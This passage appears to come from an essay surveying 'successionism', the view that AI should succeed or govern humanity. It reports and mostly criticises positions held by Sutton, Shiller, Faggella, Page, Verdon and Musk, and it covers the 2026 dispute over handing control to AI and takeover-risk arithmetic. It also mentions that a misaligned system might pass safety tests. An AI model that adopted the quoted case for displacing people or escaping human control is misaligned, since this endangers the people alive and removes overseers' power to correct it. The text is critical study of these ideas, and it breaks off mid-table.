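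Sutton doesn't always sound sure that succession is inevitable. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a June 2023 discussion in Toronto at which Sutton and the other speakers broadly agreed that culture and individual decisions can change the course of technology, even though its progress can seem inevitable. If so, people have a choice about succession, and they need reasons for thinking it good.

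### Mind children and artilects

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the image that later successionists keep returning to. His 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". According to Truthdig, he wrote a year later that he had cheerfully concluded that humanity was "in its last century", and that he was offering advice on how to speed things up. He expected machines to take over their own design and construction and then no longer need the people who first built them.

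Moravec was cheerful because he thought of the machines as heirs. Much of what people prize in themselves, including language, science and music, is passed on by teaching rather than through genes, and a machine could learn it too. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and run the world differently. This appealing comparison is weaker if the machines take over before people have lived out their lives.

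Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, included the danger to humanity in his case for machine successors. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts a political struggle over whether to build "artilects", his name for godlike machines vastly more intelligent than people. He calls the supporters Cosmists, who regard building artilects as humanity's highest purpose, and the opponents Terrans, who want to stop them because artilects might exterminate us. De Garis expected the struggle to end in a war that would kill billions.

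A Cosmist knows that the machines may destroy humanity and wants to build them anyway. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, though he openly dreaded what they might bring. His frankness makes him a much clearer case of accepting extinction risk than Moravec, who mostly predicts, or Hinton, who in 2015 was talking about political terror. But the Cosmists are a faction de Garis predicted, so the book shows his own views but not how many others shared them.

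### Sutton's case for letting go

Sutton has said similar things for a decade. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that in a 2015 talk he imagined that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023 he said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In an interview published in January 2024, he told the magazine, "Biological extinction, that's not the point." He said the light of humanity, by which he meant our understanding, intelligence and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans".

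Sutton compared AIs to children in an essay by the journalist David A. Price, which the Wall Street Journal published in October 2025. In the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He added that humanity's disappearance would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back" from becoming as good as possible.

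Sutton said that he could accept an AI killing everyone on the condition that humanity really stood in the way of something better. He didn't say who would decide whether it did, or how, and the AIs that wanted humanity gone would presumably be among those deciding.

His objection to control is partly moral. By Rifat's account, he told the Toronto audience that it was arrogant to presume human goals are best and that it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He thought self-driving cars should remain tools but some AIs should be more like citizens. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so AIs needn't share all of ours.

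Sutton's own prediction weakens the comparison with citizens. People with conflicting goals keep the peace partly because none of them can overpower all the rest. That protection disappears if the most intelligent beings end up with the resources and the power, as he expects. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage with him, answered that the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to accept, because people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, often without intending to.

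The button to turn off a child is horrifying because we know that a child is a person. We also know roughly what sort of adult the child will become, and that millions of other adults will be able to restrain one who turns violent. We don't yet know any of this about a superintelligence. Patel pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human, and said that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them. Good parents try to pass on honesty and a refusal to do harm, even though they don't plan a child's career. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. There may be none, but parents raise decent children without settling that question.

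Sutton sees another reason for pride in the arrival of designed intelligence. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He counts designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, because designers will understand what they make. But companies produce today's AI systems mainly by training them on huge amounts of data, and nobody understands the results well. The makers of such a successor would understand how it works no better than parents understand how a baby works.

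He is also working on the technology, and in 2026 he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes the target as a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

### Shiller's academic defence

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in the journal *Bioethics*, that we should "engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. He starts from the principle that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He also assumes that we will soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.

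Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion people whose lives rate six out of ten or ten billion artificial beings whose lives rate nine. The second population would have 50 percent more welfare. Nobody in either population exists yet, so choosing the second takes nothing from the people who would have made up the first. People alive today would bear some of the loss, because they would have no descendants, but nobody would have to kill them. They could stop having children and live out their lives.

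If Shiller's assumption is true, his conclusion isn't absurd. But anyone who could choose every trait of an artificial mind would have solved alignment, and could create beings that were happy to live alongside people. To rule out coexistence, he has to argue that resources are scarce and that each human uses some that might support a better life. That may be true on one crowded planet. But the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and successors able to use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share.

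The assumption also makes his argument a poor defence of building superintelligence now. Companies today can't choose a system's traits that precisely, which is why Hubinger could say that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving the problem. Shiller's paper is about what people should do if they could have exactly the successors they wanted, so it gives no reason to accept a high risk of being replaced by something else.

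### Faggella's test of worthiness

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast and has organised symposia on the subject, says a worthy successor would have such power and wisdom that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He says it must have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep remaking itself and to generate new kinds of experience and value. He calls what such a being would carry forward "potentia", which Shapiro tentatively interprets as the spark of life.

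Under these criteria, a superintelligence would be unworthy if it felt nothing or if it filled the galaxy with copies of a single contented thought. For this reason, Faggella has called the present race to build AI reckless. The astronomer Martin Rees sets a similar condition in the title of his episode of Faggella's podcast, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence, but the title calls for stepping aside only if the machines are conscious.

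A successor could be worthy by Faggella's standard and still treat us terribly, because kindness to people isn't one of his two traits. In a comment under Aaronson's post about their conversation, he suggested that the Golden Rule is mostly a mammalian habit and that minds thousands of times beyond ours may have nothing like it. He said he probably hoped that Aaronson was right and that some fundamental moral truth would protect us, but he wasn't "wildly optimistic" about it.

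Faggella's test is also hard to apply if his view of alien morality is right. In the conversation he said that a future AI's values would probably be as far beyond us as ours are beyond a sea snail. A snail cannot judge which human would make a worthy ruler. If we are in the snail's place, we could gladly prefer the right successor over a monstrous one only by luck. He could answer that people need only check for consciousness and the capacity to grow, and can leave the rest to the successor. The decision would then depend on being able to detect consciousness in a machine.

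### The dispute over the label

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave successionism its name, but the philosopher Émile Torres thinks the name exempts too many people from criticism. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes two ways of ending the human species. In one, people build autonomous AIs from scratch, and these displace us like an invasive species. In the other, people become something else by redesigning their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many in Silicon Valley reject the first and hope for the second. Torres calls both "pro-extinctionism" and expects the two camps to argue more and more publicly over which kind of extinction is best.

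Someone may want transformed "posthumans" to arrive without wanting ordinary people to disappear, a position Torres calls the coexistence view. The argument is that this view would also end the species. Once posthumans ran the world, biological people would be useless to them but would still consume land, energy and other things posthumans could use. Torres thinks it totally implausible that they would keep us for long. On this argument, anyone who wants posthumans to rule is working towards our extinction, whether or not they say so.

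Torres is right that terminology can obscure a great deal. Some longtermists use "humanity" for both our species and its posthuman descendants, so *Homo sapiens* could vanish without what they call human extinction. People who say they oppose extinction may therefore not all want to save the same thing. Torres's 2024 article in Truthdig quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

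But the argument proves less than Torres claims. People keep many things they have no use for, such as wildlife reserves and ruined abbeys, and they care for grandparents who produce nothing. Whether posthumans kept us would depend on their goodwill and on how little of their resources we used. Our existence would be precarious, which is a good reason to be wary of creating posthumans, but it doesn't show that everyone who hopes for them wants us dead. Torres cites Dario Amodei's remark that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

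The evidence about Peter Thiel, the technology investor, is similar. When a New York Times columnist asked him in June 2025 whether the human race should endure, he hesitated long enough for the columnist to remark on it, then said yes. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, sets this beside Thiel's wish, expressed moments later, for people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. A person can wish for such a radical transformation and also want everyone alive to be part of it.

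The two routes also differ in what happens to people. If everybody chose to upload, and uploading preserved the person, the species would end without anyone dying. It is very doubtful that uploading would preserve the person, and if it didn't, everyone who uploaded would have killed themselves by mistake. An AI takeover could kill eight billion people against their will. Extinction risk, meaning the probability that every human is killed, includes the takeover but not the voluntary change. Somebody could reasonably think it a pity if *Homo sapiens* slowly disappeared by choice, but an atrocity if a machine wiped it out.

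Writers also disagree about the wider comparison between people who love machines and people who despise humanity. In a 2023 book, the critic Adam Kirsch describes a "revolt against humanity" in which transhumanists and radical environmentalists converge, according to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Torres does see one difference, in that most environmentalists and pessimists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary, whereas replacement by AI is compatible with violence.

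A position similar to succession would have AI govern people but not replace them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to an all-powerful AI. The pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would hand over most high-stakes decisions, but only to AIs that people had aligned and tested well. Critics can fairly call a permanent handover an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose control of its future. Its supporters reply that giving up control on purpose is different from losing it.

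### Whether the heirs would be conscious

If only consciousness matters and the machines have none, a galaxy full of them is worth no more than a galaxy full of clocks. There is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Aaronson speculates that human minds may be special in that nobody can copy, predict or rewind them, perhaps because they depend on quantum information that cannot be duplicated. Ordinary software can be copied and rerun, so on this view an AI like today's would lack that special quality.

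Vanessa Kosoy challenged this idea in the comments on Aaronson's post. Aaronson replied that he would change his speculations if evidence undermined them, and counted this in their favour. Kosoy then asked how anyone could get such evidence without a way to measure consciousness. She imagined an evil scientist who kidnaps a baby, Alice, overnight and replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one that he has prepared and recorded. Alice grows up and marries Bob, but the scientist could now in principle copy her. Kosoy asked whether Bob should stop loving Alice if he finds out, and whether she would suddenly become conscious if the scientist's records burned.

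Kosoy's story makes the quantum proposal look arbitrary, because we judge that other people are conscious from what they do. The way Alice talks about her feelings is good evidence that she has them, because it comes from growing up as a person. Similar talk from a chatbot is weak evidence, because the chatbot was trained on an enormous quantity of human writing about feelings and would probably say much the same whether it felt anything or not.

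Uncertainty on this point sharply reduces the risk that a successionist should accept. Anna valued the world without superintelligence at 100 points and a superintelligence that goes well at 101. Suppose she values a world of flourishing, conscious machines at 200 points and a world of unconscious ones at zero. If she thinks the machines have at least a 50% chance of flourishing, the machine world averages 100 points or more and she will accept any risk of human extinction. If she thinks the chance is 25%, the average is 50 points and her limit falls to about 2%. If she also sees a 25% chance that the machines would be conscious but miserable, which she values at minus 200 points, the average drops to zero and her limit returns to the original 1%.

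A successionist can respond by assigning machine minds a much higher value. If machine minds spread across the galaxy would be worth a million points, even a one in a thousand chance of them would be worth a thousand on average, ten times the value of the human world. But a future that large also strengthens the case for waiting. If the machine civilisation would last for a billion years, with each year counting equally, spending a century on finding out how to make it conscious and happy would lose only one ten-millionth of its value, so even a very small improvement in the odds would justify the delay.

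Sutton could avoid the problem by saying that only intelligence matters. When he spoke to Jacobin, he grouped understanding, intelligence and consciousness together, qualifying consciousness with "if you will". But if only intelligence mattered, a universe of brilliant machines in which nobody ever felt anything would be a triumph. Very few people would want that on reflection, and it is hard to see who would benefit from it.

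### What a race would produce

Even conscious machines might make bad successors. Companies competing to build AI choose systems that customers will pay for and that outperform their rivals' systems. The system that ended up in control would be the one best at gaining control, and that process does not favour kindness, joy or any of Faggella's traits. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who would outlaw such projects, told Jacobin that Sutton and Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to play "dice with humanity's future".

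Sutton's answer is partly that the present isn't worth defending. He told Patel he thought the current situation was "pretty bad" and was therefore open to change. Patel replied that Russians under the tsar also had good reason to want change, and would have been wise to ask what kind before they supported the Bolshevik Revolution. Sutton then warned against entitlement, and said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one would like. But building a superintelligence also imposes something on the future, and does so far more drastically than not building one.

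Successionists therefore have an alignment problem of their own. They need AI to have the qualities they admire, even if it doesn't obey people, and nobody knows how to ensure either. Someone who sincerely wants a worthy successor should want much of the research that safety advocates call for, and should be just as alarmed by a race to build AI.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery rejects choosing an AI over our own descendants on the grounds that the AI would be better. She allows one exception. If human extinction were nearly certain anyway, she thinks it would be worth trying to leave a good AI behind.

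To explain the difference, she compares two changes. In the first, our ape ancestors gradually turned into us, and she would accept descendants who differed from us as much as we differ from those apes. In the second, which is imaginary, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Most readers will feel that the chimpanzees lost something, even though the llamas are good. A successionist can reply that AI has learned from human writing, so it is closer to an adopted child than to livestock. That is partly fair, but people choose to adopt, and they don't expect adoption to end their ability to have children.

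### The claims of people already alive

Eight billion people are alive now, and most of them want to go on living. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. For the same reason, a larger or happier population of machines wouldn't by itself justify killing the people who are alive now. Strict utilitarians, who think that only total welfare matters, may accept the killing in both cases if nothing else is at stake. Most other people will take that as a reason to doubt utilitarianism.

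Peaceful versions of succession escape this objection. Shiller's needn't involve killing anyone, and Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. But that requirement is very hard to reconcile with his calm about extinction. If he means it, it rules out nearly everything that makes his view alarming. An AI that decided to wipe out humanity would be imposing that change on people. So would a company that built a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone, since most of the people at risk have never agreed to it.

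Successionists often accuse people who raise such objections of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species. Page accused Elon Musk of it. The accusation is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine's suffering couldn't matter because the machine isn't human. If a machine can suffer, its suffering counts, and people who create such machines will owe them something.

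The claims of those already alive don't depend on their species, though. If the Earth were home to eight billion conscious robots and somebody proposed to wipe them out to make room for a more intelligent model, the objection would be the same. It would also be the same if the newcomers were gifted humans. The people who made "speciesism" a criticism were mostly defending animals, and they argued that a pig's pain matters even though the pig isn't clever. A successionist who thinks greater intelligence entitles machines to our place is ranking beings by intelligence, as those people opposed doing. One who says that human interests count fully but the machines' interests outweigh them is no longer objecting to speciesism and is returning to the argument about total welfare.

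### Better for whom

Sutton asked Patel's listeners to stop being human-centric for a moment and take the point of view of the universe. As far as anyone knows, the universe has no point of view, and so no preference about whether it contains intelligent machines. If things are valuable only because they matter to somebody, then anyone who claims that succession would be better has to say who it would be better for, and the people making that judgement today are all human.

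The successionist's best answer is that if the machines were conscious, their lives would matter to them, and they might value things that we can't imagine. This is right, and it defeats the idea that value must disappear when people do. But it doesn't yet give us a reason to create the machines. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom used, machines that are never built have no complaint, while the eight billion people who would die to make room for them have a very serious one.

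So successionists must hold that a world can be better because it contains more good lives, even if nobody would be worse off without them. Many of their opponents hold this too. Anyone who says that extinction would be terrible mainly because trillions of people would never be born is counting lives that don't exist, and a successionist can ask why unborn machines should count for less. That question is much more awkward for longtermists than for someone who fears extinction because it would kill her children. But a longtermist can accept that conscious machines count just as much and still want people to survive. If there is room for everyone, a future with both would contain more good lives than one with machines alone.

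## Support for succession inside the AI industry

Sutton and Faggella publicly argue for succession under their own names. Few people who run or work for the large AI companies have done so, and most of what is known about their views on succession comes from other people's accounts of private conversations.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was running the company in 2015, a year after it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind. At Elon Musk's birthday party that year, Page and Musk argued about the future of digital minds. In a 2023 television interview with Tucker Carlson, Musk said that he had wanted to make sure humanity would be all right, and that Page had called him a speciesist.

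The physicist Max Tegmark gives a fuller version in his book *Life 3.0*. David Price retold it in the Wall Street Journal essay that also quotes Sutton. According to the extracts on Slashdot, Page made a "passionate" argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. Slashdot dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out, but Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* correctly dates the party to 2015.

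Musk and Tegmark tell much the same story, which makes it hard to dismiss, but neither is neutral. Musk later helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Page doesn't seem to have publicly given his own version, and the wording depends on Tegmark's memory of a spoken argument.

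If Tegmark remembered the word "desirable" correctly, Page wanted digital minds to have their chance, even in a contest that people might lose. But the story includes no estimate of the danger, and Page may have expected people to live on happily beside digital minds even if they won. The story is good evidence that the head of a leading AI company favoured succession in some form, but much weaker evidence that he accepted extinction.

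### Wanting speed and accepting replacement

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded it in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning it doesn't matter to the movement whether minds run on living cells.

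Verdon, e/acc's founder, chose those words himself, so they are better evidence than a story from a party. They show that he wouldn't regard replacing biological minds with artificial ones as a loss in itself, but they don't show that he wants anyone to die, or how likely he thinks that is.

The movement's well-known supporters have said much less. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Sam Altman of OpenAI once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me." Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build extremely efficient computers. Balaji Srinivasan, another investor in the company, promotes "network states", communities run independently of existing governments.

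Vox overstates the case when it presents Andreessen, Tan and Altman as technology heavyweights who have "come on board" with the successionist vision. Altman's post is a boast about speed, and probably a joke. An investor may back a computer company to make money, and may like a movement's hostility to regulation without sharing its founder's views about the cosmos. Andreessen has dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error, so, like LeCun, he sees no such risk to accept.

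The two positions differ in whether their holders would still want to hurry if they expected AI to replace people. Verdon's line about the biological substrate suggests that he might. The quotes from the others don't show whether they would, and most people who want faster AI because it could cure diseases or make them rich presumably would not.

### Two parties for a worthy successor

Faggella has held at least two gatherings for people interested in AI as a worthy successor. In June 2025, WIRED reported on the first, which took place in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. According to Tangermann in *Perchance to Dream*, Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that the guests included "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" and founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He said he had organised the event because the big laboratories know that AGI "is likely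 to end humanity" and don't talk about it.

This account comes from the party's host, who had good reason to make the guest list sound impressive. The invitation also covered a wide range of opinion. Tangermann describes the subject as a future in which humanity deliberately gives up its power, or perhaps its existence, to a superhuman intelligence. A guest could have been curious about humanity giving up power but horrified by the idea of its extinction.

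The second meeting, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, is better documented because a Vox reporter was there. She was allowed in on condition that, of the people she quoted, she named only the main speakers. She writes that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy.

Not everyone who attended supported succession, though. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, used his speech to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was brave to come, because this was probably "the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. Faggella, who would like the view to spread, evidently thought it was rare outside that room. The Vox article, by contrast, says it is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Both could be right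 if only a few people hold the view but they are in influential positions.

The guests also disagreed with one another. Over drinks, a biologist told the reporter that AI should work out how to merge people with machines, and that people should then take it "off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and humanity's. He accepted that only a select group would make the transition. Other guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue.

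A researcher at a major AI company went further, saying it would be all right if humans didn't survive at all. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they have learned from human writing. "So on the cosmic level," he said cheerfully, "I'm okay with it."

This is the plainest reported acceptance of human extinction by an employee of a leading AI company. A journalist heard it directly and published it under her outlet's name, so it is much more reliable than a rumour. But readers can't learn which company the man works for, what his job is, or whether he would say the same on reflection. He also gave no probability. Someone can be at peace with an outcome he considers unlikely, and it is unclear from the account whether this man would choose to run a serious risk of extinction.

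His reason is weak too. Libraries also preserve human writing, but few people would be consoled if libraries outlasted everyone who could read. The human spirit would live on in a sense worth caring about only if the systems understood or valued what they had learned, and training on human text doesn't guarantee this.

### The cheerful apocalyptics

In a Wall Street Journal essay, David Price used the name "cheerful apocalyptics" for people who asked why it would matter if machines took over. He had been used to two camps in AI, optimists who thought alignment would work and "doomers" who wanted to pause before AI killed everyone. He described the cheerful apocalyptics' view as a niche position with some influential believers.

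Price asked Jaron Lanier how common this view was. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it. In the New Yorker in March 2025, he had described a "crazy" idea he kept hearing at AI conferences, that people with children become too committed to the human species. He told Price that AI researchers often made such remarks at dinners and parties. According to Lanier, they think a "mind virus" leads other people to favour humans over AI, and that humans ought to get out of the way. He said that few people believe this, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence".

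Lanier's impression deserves some weight because he has spent decades among the people he is describing. But he is also a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley, he named none of the believers, and he was reporting what people say socially. Some researchers may say such things to shock others without meaning them, which could explain how the idea could come up at every party and still have few sincere believers.

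His judgement about influence is harder to check than his judgement about numbers. Page fits it, if Tegmark's account is right. Sutton has enormous prestige but, as Landymore points out, doesn't give orders at a big technology company or design its models. Sutton said openly that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable under a condition, but he didn't say he hoped for it. Landymore's headline about leading figures "secretly hoping" that AI will wipe out humankind therefore misdescribes him.

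An employee reportedly left Musk's company xAI in 2025 over views of this kind. If the report is accurate, one person there held them, and the company may not have welcomed it. One departure doesn't show how common the views are. If people can lose their jobs for expressing them, more will speak only anonymously, and outsiders will find it harder to judge how many people hold them.

### Musk's biological bootloader

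In August 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts the main operating system when a computer is switched on. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, opens with Musk's tweet and calls humans "an intermediary step". According to Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), Davis proposes that creating our successors might itself fulfil humanity's purpose.

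On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In 2014, he had hoped that humans were more than a bootloader for superintelligence.

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had earlier called such views common among AI researchers, wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and burned it. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, understood Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, was more tentative. She thought Musk, who had first taken an interest in AI to fight Page's successionism, now seemed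 to have made peace with the possibility of succession.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning but still worried about AI safety. The context partly supports this reading, since Musk was replying to a post that pointed out he had been using the abbreviation "SI", for superintelligence, in 2014. He was probably alluding to his old tweet, and a one-line joke about it is weak evidence of what he wants for humanity.

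The bootloader metaphor doesn't settle the matter either. A computer keeps its bootloader after the operating system starts, though the program does nothing until the next restart. Taken literally, the metaphor suggests that people would become irrelevant but not necessarily extinct. Musk's other remarks fit this reading better. That autumn he repeated his long-held view that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. In that comparison, people would be alive and cared for but have no say in how things are run.

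Still, the critics have a point, because Musk called it a success for humanity to have launched superintelligence into space, without making that success depend on people being around to share it. Together with his 2025 remark that he would like to be alive to see superhuman AI even if it turned out badly, the post suggests that he has become more relaxed about a future he once argued with Page to prevent, but it doesn't show what risk of extinction he would accept.

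### The dispute over handing power to AI

A related argument began in November 2026 over whether people should let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

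Mills supported her account with Amodei's public remarks. In February he told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order human assistants around. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But Mills quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

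Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, he wrote, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He called handing government to AI a "terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which he described his view as mixed. He also thought there might have to be limits on how independently AI systems build the next generation of AI.

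The distinction is useful but less sharp than he makes it sound. A system that allocates a country's hospital beds or decides who gets a loan falls somewhere between a task, like driving a car, and government, like passing laws. If AI took over enough such jobs one at a time, it could end up running most of society without anyone having voted for that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address the earlier remarks Mills had quoted.

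Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams doesn't, because he thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. He also thought the original charge was uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI model write code has already handed it some decisions. The published quotations support Mowshowitz's view of Amodei better than Williams's, but Amodei's denial isn't much evidence of what Anthropic's employees think.

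Rival executives had already publicly opposed succession. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, he and his colleague Greg Brockman said in an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

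Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In Mills's second report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he says that they repeat slogans about human control without making different products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. As the public turned against AI, Amodei stood to gain from the accusation, as his rivals did from their slogans. But the accusation is hard to answer unless Altman can say what limit he would set and how he would enforce it. Mowshowitz suspects that most companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan.

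A month earlier, Ball had said in a lecture at Harvard that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that, in his view, people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball said he despised the consensus. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. Others in the field deny sharing the consensus, including the AI safety researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, who both reject a handover, according to Mowshowitz.

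### Losing control without dying out

Supporting a handover is very different from accepting extinction. A person who wants AI to run the world may also want it to look after people for as long as possible. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he would not choose this outcome but far preferred it to his worst fear, the death of everyone. He would disagree with the researcher on the hotel balcony about whether humans need to survive.

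Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she doesn't think this view is popular. Most of the people she meets want humanity to survive, but a worrying number of them hope that AI will take charge of it. People who hope for this may be accepting an existential catastrophe, but not the death of everyone.

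A handover can nevertheless make extinction more likely. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, *p₂* is the probability that AI takes over the important decisions, and handing them over on purpose makes it equal to one. In the earlier example, the AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of starting with goals that conflict with human flourishing, and otherwise has a 50% chance of going wrong later. A deliberate handover raises the probability of catastrophe from about 20%, when the chance of a takeover was 30%, to 65% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5).

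A supporter would reply that nobody should hand over power to such a system. They would wait until research and testing had cut the chance of conflicting goals to, say, 5% and the chance of later failure to 10%. The total risk would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%, which is lower than the risk of continuing with the original system. So a person could sincerely favour a handover to reduce the risk of extinction. They would have to trust the tests a great deal, and Häggström's warning that a misaligned system may know how to pass them applies fully here, because nobody could correct the mistake after a handover.

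## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Surveys of computer scientists about the danger of intelligent machines date back to the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American colleagues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that some of them answered a question about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie asked about the size of the danger, and most later surveys have done the same. The results still have some bearing on how many researchers accept a risk of extinction, because researchers must believe the risk exists before they can accept it.

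### A median of 5%

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known of these surveys in October 2023. It wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 of them responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a revised version appeared in a journal under the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

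Respondents estimated how good or bad it would be for humanity, in the long run, to have machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

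| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
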